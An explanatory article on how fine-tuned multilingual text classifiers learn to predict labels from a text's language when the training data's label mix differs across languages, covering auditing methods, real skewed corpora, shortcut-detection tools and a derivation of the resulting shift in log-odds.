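# When fine-tuned language models predict labels from the language of the text: causes, tests and remedies for shortcuts on non-task attributes

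## What a language shortcut is

A text classifier assigns each text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, or one to five stars. Many classifiers work in several languages, and their builders usually want a message and its translation to get the same label. A classifier has learned a language shortcut when it treats the language of a text as evidence for a label, because some labels were more common in one language than in another in its training data. It may then label a lukewarm product review favourable in French and unfavourable in English, although one is a translation of the other.

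### Fine-tuning and multilingual encoders

Most classifiers of this kind start from a language model that somebody else has trained. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described a two-stage recipe in *BERT*. In the first stage, pre-training, they picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a large body of unlabelled text, hid most of them, and trained a network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. The second stage, fine-tuning, starts from the pre-trained weights and continues training on labelled examples of one task.

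BERT is an encoder. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the whole text around the token. For classification, Devlin and colleagues put a special marker in front of every input and took the marker's final vector as a summary of the text. A classification head, which is one new layer of weights, turns this vector into a score for each label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training lowers the loss, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Fine-tuning adjusts the head's weights and all of BERT's existing ones, about 110 million in the smaller version, so it can change both what the summary vector contains and how the head uses it.

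Large generative language models, which write out their answers, can also classify texts, but small fine-tuned classifiers are still used because they are fast and cheap. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a specialised model responds in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a generative one takes half a second to five seconds and can cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision.

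Multilingual BERT (mBERT) applies the same approach to many languages. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (Pires, Schlinger and Garrette, 2019) describes it as a 12-layer network pre-trained on the Wikipedia pages of 104 languages with one shared vocabulary. Its input includes no marker of the language. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) introduced XLM-R, which works in much the same way but was pre-trained on more than two terabytes of filtered web text in 100 languages.

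Such encoders are useful because a developer can fine-tune them on labelled English and then use them in other languages. A common test of this is XNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in 15 languages. The task, natural language inference, is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. After fine-tuning on English pairs, XLM-R averaged 80.9% accuracy across the languages, 14.6 points above mBERT.

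### Balanced totals and skewed cells

Suppose a company fine-tunes such an encoder on 1,000 product reviews, distributed like this:

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| English | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

A developer who looks only at the totals will miss the problem, because half the reviews are French and half are positive. These totals give the marginal distributions, or how often each language or each label occurs by itself. The four inner numbers give the joint distribution, or how often each label occurs together with each language. The joint distribution is unbalanced, since 80% of the French reviews are positive, compared with 20% of the English ones.

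Language in this example is a non-task attribute, a property of the input that should not decide the label. Other non-task attributes include dialect, the source of a text and the gender of its author. A cell is the set of examples that share one label and one attribute value, such as the 400 positive French reviews. A training set is skewed when the mix of labels differs between languages, whether or not the totals are equal.

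A program that ignores the review and answers "positive" for French and "negative" for English would get 800 of the 1,000 reviews right. Its rule is a shortcut, meaning that it works on the training data because an attribute is correlated with the label there, and it fails where that correlation is missing. On new reviews, half of them positive in each language, the program would do no better than chance. A fine-tuned model can also use the content of the review and rely on the language only in doubtful cases, which is harder to notice.

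Developers commonly set aside a random part of their data for testing. In this dataset, that part has roughly the same 80–20 split in each language as the rest, so a model that relies on language also gains accuracy on the test, and developers can't detect the shortcut from the test score.

Whether relying on language is a fault depends on how the model is used. If French customers really are happier, and the company wants only the best guess about further reviews from the same customers, language is valid evidence. Relying on it becomes a fault when the label mix changes after training, or when the company needs equivalent reviews to be treated equally.

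### Why the language is easy to use

Some shortcuts depend on a single word, which many texts do not contain, but cues to a text's language are nearly always present. Almost every token other than names, numbers and punctuation reveals the language through spelling, script or grammar. Information about the language also helps the encoder predict hidden words during pre-training, since a hidden word in a French sentence is most likely French.

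The language of a text is easy to recover from mBERT's internal vectors. According to *LAReQA* (Roy, Constant and colleagues, 2020), Wu and Dredze (2019) identified it with over 96% accuracy at every layer, which surprised them because the model transfers so well between languages. Both findings can hold if the vectors encode language and meaning in different directions. A classification head could then use either one, but it could also combine them.

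The effect of fine-tuning on this information depends on the data and the task. In *On the Language-specificity of Multilingual BERT and the Impact of Fine-tuning*, Tanti, van der Plas and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned mBERT on English alone, once for part-of-speech tagging (marking each word as a noun, a verb and so on) and once for natural language inference. Before and after fine-tuning, they trained a separate one-layer classifier on Wikipedia text to identify which of 33 languages the text was in, using mBERT's final vectors. They trained this classifier without changing mBERT, so its score measured what the vectors already contained. The numbers are macro F1 scores in percent, which account for both missed cases and false alarms and give every class equal weight.

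| Prediction | Tagging, before | Tagging, after | Inference, before | Inference, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task labels | 51.2 | 59.6 | 29.7 | 66.3 |
| Language of the task's test texts | 78.3 | 0.3 | 49.8 | 39.2 |
| Language of Wikipedia texts | 59.3 | 0.5 | 97.0 | 97.2 |

Tanti and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganises the model's limited capacity to favour the task, which leaves the model less able to tell languages apart. Fine-tuning for tagging removes this ability almost entirely. Fine-tuning for inference reduces it modestly on the task's own sentence pairs and not at all on Wikipedia text, where a simple classifier could still identify the language about as well as before.

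The near-zero scores may partly reflect a badly trained language classifier. Tanti and colleagues tuned the training settings only for the task labels and reused them for the language classifier. In the tagging experiment, the classifier's learning rate (the size of each training step) was therefore a hundred times larger after fine-tuning than before. They also used a second measurement that avoids this problem, grouping the vectors into clusters and scoring how closely the clusters matched the languages, from 0 to 100. On the tasks' own test texts, the match fell from 49.2 to 10.4 after fine-tuning on tagging and from 35.1 to 6.8 after fine-tuning on inference. The drop in language information therefore looks real, even if the score of 0.3 overstates it.

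They also tried to remove more language information with two training methods that penalise the encoder for keeping the language readable. Tagging scores fell from 59.6 to 53.5 with one method and 56.8 with the other, and inference scores fell from 66.3 to about 62 with both. In these two tasks, at least, ordinary fine-tuning on English had already brought any benefit of losing language information.

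In English-only training, every example has the same language, so language cannot help to tell one label from another. Tanti and colleagues thought this alone was unlikely to explain the loss of language information, because English-only training had such different effects in the two tasks. Whatever the explanation, relying on language cannot lower the training loss when the language never varies.

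If a second language is added with the same label mix, guessing the label from the language is no better than guessing without it, so separating the languages would do little to lower the loss. In the skewed review set, however, the language alone raises the share of correct guesses from 50% to 80%. Training can now lower the loss by keeping French and English apart in the summary vector and tying each to a label in the head. Consistent with this, Jung and van der Plas (2024), in *Understanding the effects of language-specific class imbalance in multilingual fine-tuning*, found that languages were easier to tell apart in mBERT after fine-tuning on a skewed set than on a balanced one.

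### A short history of shortcut learning

Researchers knew about the general fault well before they studied it in multilingual classifiers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases from across the field and defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In one example, an image classifier recognised cows on grass but failed on cows elsewhere, because grass had become part of its rule for "cow". A closer parallel to language is a system that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at that hospital. Its predictions were reasonably good until it was given scans from new hospitals. A classifier can use the same mechanism in the table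 of reviews, by recognising the language of a review and combining this with the share of positive reviews in that language.

Word overlap is a well-documented early example of a shortcut in language processing. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models for natural language inference were predicting entailment whenever all the words of the second sentence also appeared in the first. In MNLI, the English training set that Tanti and colleagues also used, they counted 2,158 examples that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 had a negation in the first sentence only, so a model could handle those with another shallow rule and keep the first one. McCoy and colleagues then generated test pairs on which the overlap rule, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the wrong answer. Four models that scored high on MNLI's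 own test mostly got under 10% of these pairs right, where guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "the nurse thanked the pilot" and "the pilot thanked the nurse".

Later work moved from single cues to properties that, like language, run through a whole text. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite short texts in a formal or casual style so that style correlated with the emotion label. A fine-tuned BERT reached 89.1% accuracy on test texts with the same correlation and 30.2% on texts with the correlation reversed. The researchers also tested Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and found that larger models were not always more robust.

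### Two similar problems

Class imbalance, in its ordinary sense, concerns the label totals. If 900 of the 1,000 reviews were positive, 450 in each language, a model might well call too many reviews positive, but the labels would not lead it to treat French and English differently. The skewed set above instead has perfectly even label totals and a strong link between label and language. The traditional remedy for imbalance, which gives rarer labels more weight in the loss, does not help here because neither label is rarer. The two problems are easy to confuse because Jung and van der Plas call the skew "language-specific class imbalance", though they note that "imbalance" traditionally refers to the totals. Real datasets can have both problems.

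The other problem is weak performance in languages for which little text exists. Conneau and colleagues compared English and French, which have plenty of text, with Swahili and Urdu, which do not. They found that adding languages to a model of fixed size leaves less capacity for each one. Going from 7 to 15 languages in pre-training improved performance, especially in the languages with little text, but adding more lowered it in every language. Overall accuracy on XNLI fell from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. More text and larger models reduce this weakness. XLM-R beat the earlier XLM models by 15.7 points in Swahili and 11.4 in Urdu.

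A shortcut can arise even between languages with plenty of text, such as French and English, and adding unlabelled text in either would not change the label mix of the fine-tuning data. A model that handles Swahili poorly makes more mistakes in Swahili, but they need not favour a particular label. A model with the shortcut from the review example makes mistakes that lean towards "positive" in French and "negative" in English, and its accuracy can be the same in both. Comparing accuracy by language is therefore a poor way to distinguish the two faults, and a developer has to check which labels the model predicts too often in each language. Even that check is not conclusive, because a model that understands little of a text may default to one label. The two faults can also reinforce each other, because the less a model gets from the content of a text, the more its predictions can depend on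 the language.

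## Checking whether labels depend on language in the training data

A developer can use one table and two short calculations to check, before training, whether the label mix differs across languages. The steps below also work for any other attribute the developer can record for each text.

### The audit step by step

The audit starts by giving every text a language tag. Many collections already store one, and where it is missing, developers use a language identifier, a small classifier that guesses the language of a text. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, had native-speaker volunteers mark the language of web text in 109 languages, ran eight popular identifiers on it, and concluded that existing tests overestimate accuracy on web text for many languages. Some lines have no single correct tag. The volunteers tagged "Post a Comment" as five different languages, and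 the researchers dropped all lines of fewer than ten characters because identifying their language made little sense.

Closely related languages are even harder to identify. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) describes an identifier built to tell them apart, which was most precise when combined with a second identifier, GlotLID. A cautious auditor can run two identifiers and put the texts they tag differently in a separate group. Tagging mistakes unrelated to the labels make language and label look less related than they are. Mistakes can also make them look more related if they correlate with the labels. For example, if short reviews are mostly positive and the identifier tends to tag short reviews as Italian, Italian reviews will look more positive than they are.

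Next comes a table of labels by language. Jung and van der Plas built a skewed set on purpose from the French and English parts of XNLI, with equal numbers of French and English pairs:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| English | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% |

Each label makes up a third of the whole set, so the totals look perfect.

The attribute-only baseline, which can be computed from such a table, is the accuracy of a program that sees only the language of each example and always answers with the most common label in that language. Here the program answers "entailment" for French and "contradiction" for English, and is right 50% of the time. Without the language, it would be right 33.3% of the time.

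This baseline misses any skew that leaves the most common label unchanged. If 90% of French texts and 60% of English texts were neutral, the program would answer "neutral" for both and gain nothing from the language. Mutual information does not have this blind spot. It measures how much knowing the language reduces the uncertainty about the label, and it is zero only if every language has the same label mix. To compute it, take each cell's share of all examples and divide it by the share the cell would have if label and language were unrelated. Then average the base-2 logarithms of these ratios, weighting each cell by its actual share:

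I = Σ p(label, language) × log₂ [ p(label, language) / (p(label) × p(language)) ]

In the XNLI mix, each of the six cells would hold 1/6 of the data if label and language were unrelated. French entailment and English contradiction each hold 1/4, or 1.5 times that share. French contradiction and English entailment each hold 1/12, or half of it. The neutral cells hold exactly 1/6 and add nothing to the mutual information, since the logarithm of 1 is 0. The mutual information is therefore 2 × (1/4 × 0.585 − 1/12 × 1), or about 0.13 bits. Three equally common labels carry log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty, so knowing the language removes about 8% of it.

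Jung and van der Plas made a second skewed set from Amazon reviews in six languages, where the label is the number of stars. In French, Spanish and Japanese, the share of reviews rises in equal steps from about 7% for one star to 33.3% for five. In German, English and Chinese, it falls from 33.3% to about 7% in the same steps. The attribute-only baseline is 33.3%, compared with 20% for guessing without knowing the language. The mutual information between language and label is about 0.17 bits, out of 2.32 bits of label entropy.

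The last step is to test whether chance could explain the dependence, since any finite sample shows some. A permutation test shuffles the language tags among the texts, say 1,000 times, and recomputes the mutual information after each shuffle. If hardly any shuffles reach the value from the unshuffled data, chance is a poor explanation. With two languages and three labels, chance alone produces roughly 0.05 bits on average in 30 examples, but only 0.0014 bits in 1,000, so the 0.13 bits above would be well above the chance level in all but very small datasets. In a very large dataset, even a trivial dependence is almost always statistically significant, so the developer also has to consider its size.

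### Skews in real collections

Jung and van der Plas note that curated multilingual datasets often have the same label mix in every language, while in real-world data the mix can vary a lot between languages. Merging collections that different people made for different purposes is a common cause of this skew.

*Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech Recognition* (Huang, Xing and colleagues, 2020) combines seven sets of tweets in five languages, with each tweet labelled as hate speech or not. The share of hate speech is 39.7% in Spanish (4,831 tweets), 37.0% in English (83,077), 20.5% in Portuguese (1,852), 19.5% in Italian (5,671) and 8.9% in Polish (10,919). The low Polish share may not be representative of Polish speakers because, according to Huang and colleagues, the Polish set concentrates on the most popular accounts, while the others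 sampled tweets at random. All the Polish tweets come from 86 users, about 127 tweets each, so they are far from independent. A permutation test on this corpus should therefore shuffle the language tags of whole accounts, keeping each user's tweets together.

Medical data can be more lopsided. Shakeri, Farmanbar and Balog (2025), in *MultiConAD*, merged 16 datasets of speech from older people, with and without dementia, to train classifiers that detect Alzheimer's disease. The training part contains these numbers of transcripts:

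| | Alzheimer's | Mild impairment | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 78 | 70 | 156 |
| Chinese | 93 | 200 | 187 |
| Greek | 266 | 51 | 87 |
| English | 512 | 239 | 1,450 |

Two thirds of the Greek transcripts come from people with Alzheimer's, and two thirds of the English ones come from healthy people. Most of the healthy English speakers come from one study that has followed a random sample of Wisconsin's 1957 high school graduates. That study contains no dementia diagnoses, so Shakeri and colleagues labelled its participants by how many animals or foods they could name in a minute. The meaning of the label therefore also depends partly on the language.

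Their classifiers' errors tend towards the most common label for each language in the table. The classifiers they trained on all four languages together often labelled healthy Greek speakers as Alzheimer's patients and healthy Chinese speakers as mildly impaired, and labelled most Spanish speakers as healthy. Shakeri and colleagues suggest class imbalance as a possible cause. These errors do not prove that the classifiers used the language, because a classifier trained on only one language could also favour that language's most common label.

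A third example comes from a competition in telling human text from machine text. Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Content Detection Task 1*, merged three existing datasets for the multilingual part of the competition. Adding up their counts by language gives this training set:

| | Human | Machine | Machine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 229,209 | 381,467 | 62% |
| Chinese | 19,315 | 15,969 | 45% |
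| Bulgarian | 4,205 | 3,886 | 48% |
| German | 231 | 4,462 | 95% |
| Italian | 0 | 4,174 | 100% |
| Indonesian | 1,895 | 2,081 | 52% |
| Urdu | 2,085 | 1,676 | 45% |
| Arabic | 344 | 1,770 | 84% |
| Russian | 684 | 630 | 48% |

The two measures from the audit, applied to these counts, come out as follows:

| Training data | Best guess without language | Best guess with language | Mutual information |
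|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed XNLI | 33.3% | 50.0% | 0.13 bits |
| Skewed Amazon reviews | 20.0% | 33.3% | 0.17 bits |
| Hate speech | 67.0% | 67.0% | 0.03 bits |
| Dementia | 55.5% | 61.1% | 0.12 bits |
| Human or machine text | 61.7% | 62.3% | 0.01 bits |

Labels depend on language almost as strongly in the dementia corpus as in the XNLI mix that Jung and van der Plas deliberately skewed. In the hate speech corpus, the odds that a tweet is hateful are almost seven times as high in Spanish as in Polish. The mutual information reflects this difference, but the baseline does not, because most tweets in every language are harmless.

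In the detection data, both measures are close to zero, even though every Italian text in the training set is machine-made. Italian and German together make up only 1.3% of the texts, so they barely affect an average over the whole set. Developers therefore need to read the table row by row as well as checking the summary figures, or they will miss the most extreme skew in any of these corpora.

The same counts can be used to check whether labels also depend on the source of the text. The student essays include 2,196 by humans and 40,878 by machines, while the CNN news articles are all by humans. A program given only a text's source and language, which form 40 combinations, would be right 67.6% of the time. In this dataset, the source is therefore a more useful cue than the language alone.

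Merging datasets does not have to make labels depend on language. In *DuoLens*, Agrawal, Lau and colleagues (2025) built a detection dataset in eight languages, partly from the same kind of material. They counted the human and machine texts available in each language, then kept as many as they could while holding the two labels equal. The dataset has 27,260 texts of each kind. Some languages have many more texts than others, but the labels are balanced within each language. The drawback is that when a language has more texts of one kind than the other, the surplus goes unused.

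### Attributes nobody thought of

A table can only show attributes that someone thought to include. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for others with a pipeline that looks for patterns associated with a label in the data, then checks whether a trained model uses them.

UNMASK starts by giving a large language model batches of training texts without their labels. The model proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence, and writes each one as a line of Python that returns true or false for any text. Withholding the labels keeps the model from tailoring its proposals to them. Because the patterns are code, the pipeline can run them on the whole dataset and always get the same result for a given text. Another language model checks that each line of code matches its description, and the first model rewrites the lines that fail. UNMASK also merges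 patterns that are nearly the same.

To test each pattern against chance, UNMASK splits the examples into two parts and, in the first, counts how often the pattern occurs with each label. Fisher's exact test then gives the probability of a count this lopsided if pattern and label were unrelated. On MNLI, the English inference set, the language model proposed 625 patterns, and checking and merging left 172. With three labels, that makes 516 tests, of which about 26 would pass a 5% threshold by chance. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which tightens the threshold to limit the expected share of false discoveries. They also require each pattern that passes to pass again on the second part of the data. They kept the ten highest-scoring patterns.

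Up to this point UNMASK has only described the data. To test whether a classifier uses a pattern, it first looks at counterexamples, which are texts that contain the pattern but lack the label that usually goes with it. If the classifier wrongly predicts that label more often for these texts than for texts without the pattern, the pattern goes on to the final stage. There GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the true label. The line of Python checks whether the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B, a model from a different company, judges whether the label still holds. Failed edits go back to GPT-4o with feedback. If successful edits clearly lower the classifier's probability for the suspect label, UNMASK counts the pattern as one the classifier uses.

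BERT used nine of the ten MNLI patterns, and RoBERTa, a later encoder of the same type, used six. Both relied on the word overlap that McCoy and colleagues had found by hand. Removing an overlap of more than two words lowered the probability of entailment by 15 points on average. Three patterns associated with contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa, although both models had the same training data, so a developer could not have determined from the data alone which model had the fault.

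Ravuru and Srivastava draw a similar lesson from the pattern most strongly linked to a label in the data: "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. The pattern multiplied the odds of contradiction by ten, but neither model met the criteria for using it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the edits still lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points on average. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples for the drop to reach significance.

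A more convincing check used film reviews, where words such as "stupid" and "superb" correlate with the label because they express the sentiment it records. UNMASK found strong statistical links for such words, but none of the 13 patterns it could test counted as used by the model. This is correct because the edits removed particular words but kept the sentiment. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, UNMASK found mentions of religion, race and sexual orientation without access to the dataset's identity labels. Its patterns covered six of the eight identity groups in those labels, missing "male" and "female". A simpler search for the ten words most strongly tied to a label returned only insults.

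In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the true label. An edit can change more than the pattern it targets, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat the measured effects as upper limits. They say their approach cannot find shortcuts that no simple line of code can express, such as topic or style. It should be able to detect language, because a line of Python can look for common French words. But removing that pattern means translating the text, and they tested the pipeline only on English. The pipeline's first half, which needs no trained model, could still help audit multilingual data.

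Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, look for shortcuts in a classifier's weights. Their method, BEE, starts with a model that maps inputs and single words or phrases to vectors in the same space. It adds a single layer with one weight vector per class, starting from the vector of the class's name. Training pulls each weight vector towards whatever helps predict its class. BEE then collects keywords from the data, discards those that belong to the meaning of a class, and ranks the rest by how much closer they are to one class than to the class they resemble least.

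For an image classifier, the method linked "firemen" to the class "fire truck". Păduraru and colleagues tested this with 1,000 generated pictures of peafowl and another 1,000 of peafowl with firemen. The classifier recognised the bird in all of the first group but in only 5.3% of the second, and it labelled 93.4% of the second group "fire truck".

BEE does not need counterexamples, which is an advantage when a cell is empty. For example, a developer who has no Italian text written by humans cannot see whether a detector trained on the data in the table above misclassifies such text. BEE is less convenient when the attribute is language, because its candidates are keywords from the texts, and French reviews seldom contain the word "French".

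### Keeping or removing the dependence

If the labels depend on the language, the developer next needs to find out why. Some skews are plainly accidents of sampling. Two thirds of the Greek transcripts come from Alzheimer's patients because of who took part in the Greek studies, and human-written Italian texts exist even though the training data has none. Other skews reflect real differences in base rates (how common each label is in each language), as when a shop's French customers really are happier. The best evidence for telling the two apart is a random sample of the texts that the model will receive in use, labelled by hand and tabulated by language. If several such samples, taken months apart, all have the same mix of labels in each language as the training data, the difference is probably real and fairly stable.

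Keeping a real difference in label mix between languages can improve accuracy, because the language helps when a text's content leaves the label in doubt, but only while the mix stays the same. On the skewed XNLI set, the rule that uses language alone is right 50% of the time. It would be right 33.3% of the time if the label mix became equal in both languages, and 16.7% if French and English swapped their mixes. Trained models lose less than this because they also use the content, but the models that Jung and van der Plas trained on their skewed sets did worse on balanced tests than models trained on balanced data.

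Even a stable difference between languages may be wrong to use when a decision affects the writer. A moderation system trained on the hate speech corpus might remove a Spanish post and leave its Polish translation online, partly because of how the Polish tweets were collected. In *Model and Evaluation*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) train a single model on the corpus's five languages and treat equal performance across languages as a fairness goal, alongside equal treatment of authors by age, race, gender and country. Their measure adds up the differences between each language's F1 score and the average. Like a comparison of accuracy by language, it can miss errors that favour different labels in different languages.

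A developer can serve both aims by training the model to ignore the language and then adjusting its output for known base rates, which keeps the adjustment visible and easy to change. Without evidence of a real and stable difference between languages, removing the dependence is the safer choice, because the model then loses accuracy mostly on data with the same accidental skew.

Training a model of each kind and comparing their scores on a random held-out part of the same collection favours the model with the shortcut, because the held-out data has the same skew, as in the review example. Choosing among checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) on such data carries the same risk. Jung and van der Plas balanced their test sets but not their validation sets, and they kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

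In the detection data, a rule based only on language can score very differently on the development and test sets. Wang and colleagues split their merged collection at random, 70% for training and 30% for development. All 1,843 Italian texts in the development set are machine-written, so labelling every Italian text as machine-written is 100% accurate on them. For the final test, the organisers gathered new data, with 2,800 human and 2,800 machine texts in Italian before they removed duplicates and short texts, and the same rule would score about 50% on these. The accuracy of their baseline, a fine-tuned XLM-R, fell from 95.2% on the development set to 74.7% on the test set. Their results do not isolate the effect of the skew, because the test set also introduced new text generators, new subjects and six new languages.

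A developer with only a skewed held-out set can still use it by computing the accuracy for each combination of language and label, then averaging these accuracies with equal weight. This works for German, where the development set has 102 human texts, although the estimate will be rough. For Italian the set has no human texts, so the developer has to collect some first.

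## How a skewed label mix reaches the model's predictions

Under a few assumptions, the training data's table of labels by language determines how far the language of a text should shift the trained model's predictions.

### The ideal case

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) derives this effect for any non-task attribute, as the basis for a method of correcting predictions. The derivation starts from a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what. The label determines the content relevant to it, and this content and the attribute together produce the text. For instance, a reviewer's opinion determines what the review praises, and the language determines the words. Another link connects the label and the attribute, representing any correlation between them in the training data.

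The derivation needs four assumptions:

- The label affects the text only through the relevant content.
- Among texts with the same label, content and attribute are independent. Positive French reviews praise the same things as positive English ones, and equally often.
- Every attribute value occurs with every label.
- The model fits its training data, in the sense that its probability for a label equals the true share of that label among texts with the same content and attribute.

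Call the two labels 1 and 0, the relevant content c and the attribute s. Bayes' rule turns the probability of a label given the evidence into the probability of the evidence given the label. Because c and s are independent once the label is known, the evidence splits into two factors:

P(Y=1 | c, s) / P(Y=0 | c, s) = [ P(Y=1 | c) / P(Y=0 | c) ] × [ P(s | Y=1) / P(s | Y=0) ]

The left side is the model's odds for label 1. The first factor on the right is the odds from the content alone, and the second depends only on the attribute. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum. The log-odds from the content stay as they are, and the model adds a constant:

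λ(s) = log P(s | Y=1) − log P(s | Y=0)

Log-odds are measured in nats, and adding one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The constant is the same for every text with a given attribute value, and it is zero if that value is equally common under both labels.

Adding this constant gives the model the lowest possible expected loss on new data with the same skew. Training therefore pushes the model towards the constant, and nothing in ordinary training counteracts this.

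### The XNLI mix worked through

In the skewed XNLI set, 75% of the entailment pairs and 25% of the contradiction pairs are French, and the rest are English. If we ignore the neutral pairs, the constant for French is therefore ln 0.75 − ln 0.25 = ln 3, or about 1.1 nats towards entailment. For English, it is about 1.1 nats towards contradiction.

Take a pair whose content makes contradiction 70% likely. The odds of entailment are 3 to 7. French triples them to 9 to 7, which lowers the probability of contradiction to about 44%, and the model now predicts entailment. The English version of the same pair has odds of 1 to 7, so the model gives contradiction 87.5%. The table does the same calculation for other pairs:

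| Contradiction, from content alone | In French | In English |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 60% | 33% | 82% |
| 70% | 44% | 88% |
| 80% | 57% | 92% |
| 90% | 75% | 96% |
| 99% | 97% | 99.7% |

The log-odds for the two versions differ by 2.2 nats in every row, but the predicted label differs only in the rows up to 70%. French can overturn a contradiction, and English an entailment, only if the probability of that label based on the content is below 75%.

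This may be why the effect on predicted labels was modest when Jung and van der Plas tested their skewed model on data with equal label shares in both languages:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, predicted | 32.8% | 39.0% | 28.1% |
| English, predicted | 23.1% | 35.8% | 41.1% |
| Correct share in both | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The share of contradictions was 33 points higher in English than in French in the training data, and 13 points higher in the predictions. Accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 81.0% for a model trained on balanced data, a loss that a developer could easily attribute to something else. Excluding neutral predictions, the odds of entailment over contradiction among the predicted labels were about twice as high in French as in English, a gap of only 0.7 nats. A model with the full ideal constants would have a gap of 2.2 nats in its log-odds.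 Counts of predicted labels don't include shifts that left the label unchanged, so they can't show whether this model had learned the full constants or only part of them.

The gap between two languages can also be computed from their label shares, as the logarithm of the ratio between the label's odds in one language and its odds in the other. In the Twitter corpus, the odds of hate speech are almost seven times as high in Spanish as in Polish, a gap of 1.9 nats. In the training data for detecting machine-written text, German is about 12 times as common among machine texts as among human ones, so its constant is 2.5 nats towards "machine". With that constant added, a German text that is 90% likely to be human judging by its content would be rated 57% likely to be machine-written.

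### Where real models depart from the ideal

Real data often violates the second assumption. Most of the healthy English speakers in the dementia corpus come from a single study, so their transcripts probably differ in content from those of healthy Greek speakers. Language is then correlated with content even among texts with the same label, and its effect on the log-odds varies from text to text. XNLI comes closer to meeting the assumption because it has the same sentence pairs translated into each language.

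The fourth assumption is also optimistic. A model can read some languages less well than others, and it can also rely on an attribute more than the constant warrants if the attribute is especially easy to use.

Jung and van der Plas found signs that skewed training also affects how a model uses content. They used SHAP, a method that masks parts of a text to estimate how much each token adds to the probability of a label. They sorted tokens by their contribution in a model trained on balanced data, then looked at the same tokens in the skewed model. Tokens that were irrelevant in the balanced model tended to raise the probability of the label that was common in their language in the skewed one. This would be expected if the constant is spread over the many tokens that reveal the language. But informative tokens also contributed less in the skewed model, whereas the ideal model's log-odds from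 content do not change. Part of this loss may come from the measurement, because SHAP divided up probabilities here, and a shift in log-odds changes how much a word can move a probability even if its effect on the log-odds is the same.

The formula gives an infinite constant when a cell is empty. The detection data has no human-written Italian text, so an ideal model would label every Italian text as machine-written regardless of its content. A real model can only add a finite constant. The size of that constant depends on the training procedure and on what the model had learned beforehand, because the data has no counterexamples to limit it.

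### When language and label always coincide

Suppose a developer wants to train a classifier to distinguish computer code from prose, but all the code has Spanish comments and all the prose is English. The training set contains no Spanish prose and no code with English comments, so a model that recognises code and one that recognises Spanish get the same training loss, as does any mixture of the two. Which rule the model learns then depends on which is easier for it to learn.

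A 2026 study of feature strength, carried out partly by an automated research system developed at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined this case systematically. The researchers chose 37 two-valued features, meaning properties that a classifier could use whether or not they belong to the task. These included language (Spanish or English), code or prose, confident or hedged wording, true or false claims, and the presence of a particular inserted word. For each pair of features, the researchers trained a model on two of the four combinations, such as Spanish code and English prose, and tested it on the other two. A model that gives Spanish prose the same label as Spanish code has learned to classify by language.

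Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the intended feature values. Both classes drew on the same list of topics, so the topic could not reveal the label. The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-1.7B, a small generative model, to answer with one of two arbitrary letters, because category names would have revealed which feature was meant. The features formed 663 usable pairs, and the values in each pair could be matched in two ways (for example, Spanish with code or Spanish with prose), which made 1,326 contests.

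The researchers scored each contest by averaging the log-odds on the two untrained combinations, counting them as positive when they favoured the first feature and negative when they favoured the second. They then looked for a strength for each feature such that the difference between two strengths predicts the score, similar to chess ratings. If language had a strength of 10 and code a strength of 4, the model should follow the language over the code by 6 nats.

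A single strength value for each feature predicted most of the results. When the researchers left out one pair at a time and predicted it from the rest, these values explained 74% of the variance in the scores and correctly predicted the winner in 92.4% of pairs. If one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third 98.4% of the time. Differences in length, topic and paragraph layout predicted the winner no better, or barely better, than chance.

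Language and "leetspeak", a spelling that replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Both affect nearly every word of a passage. Among the weakest were lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), which a model can recognise only by understanding the text. When a classifier's training data always pairs one of these weak features with one language, the model will most likely learn the language instead. When one feature clearly prevailed over another, the margin was typically 5 to 20 nats, and even 5 nats corresponds to a probability above 99%. By comparison, the skewed XNLI mix gives a constant of 1.1.

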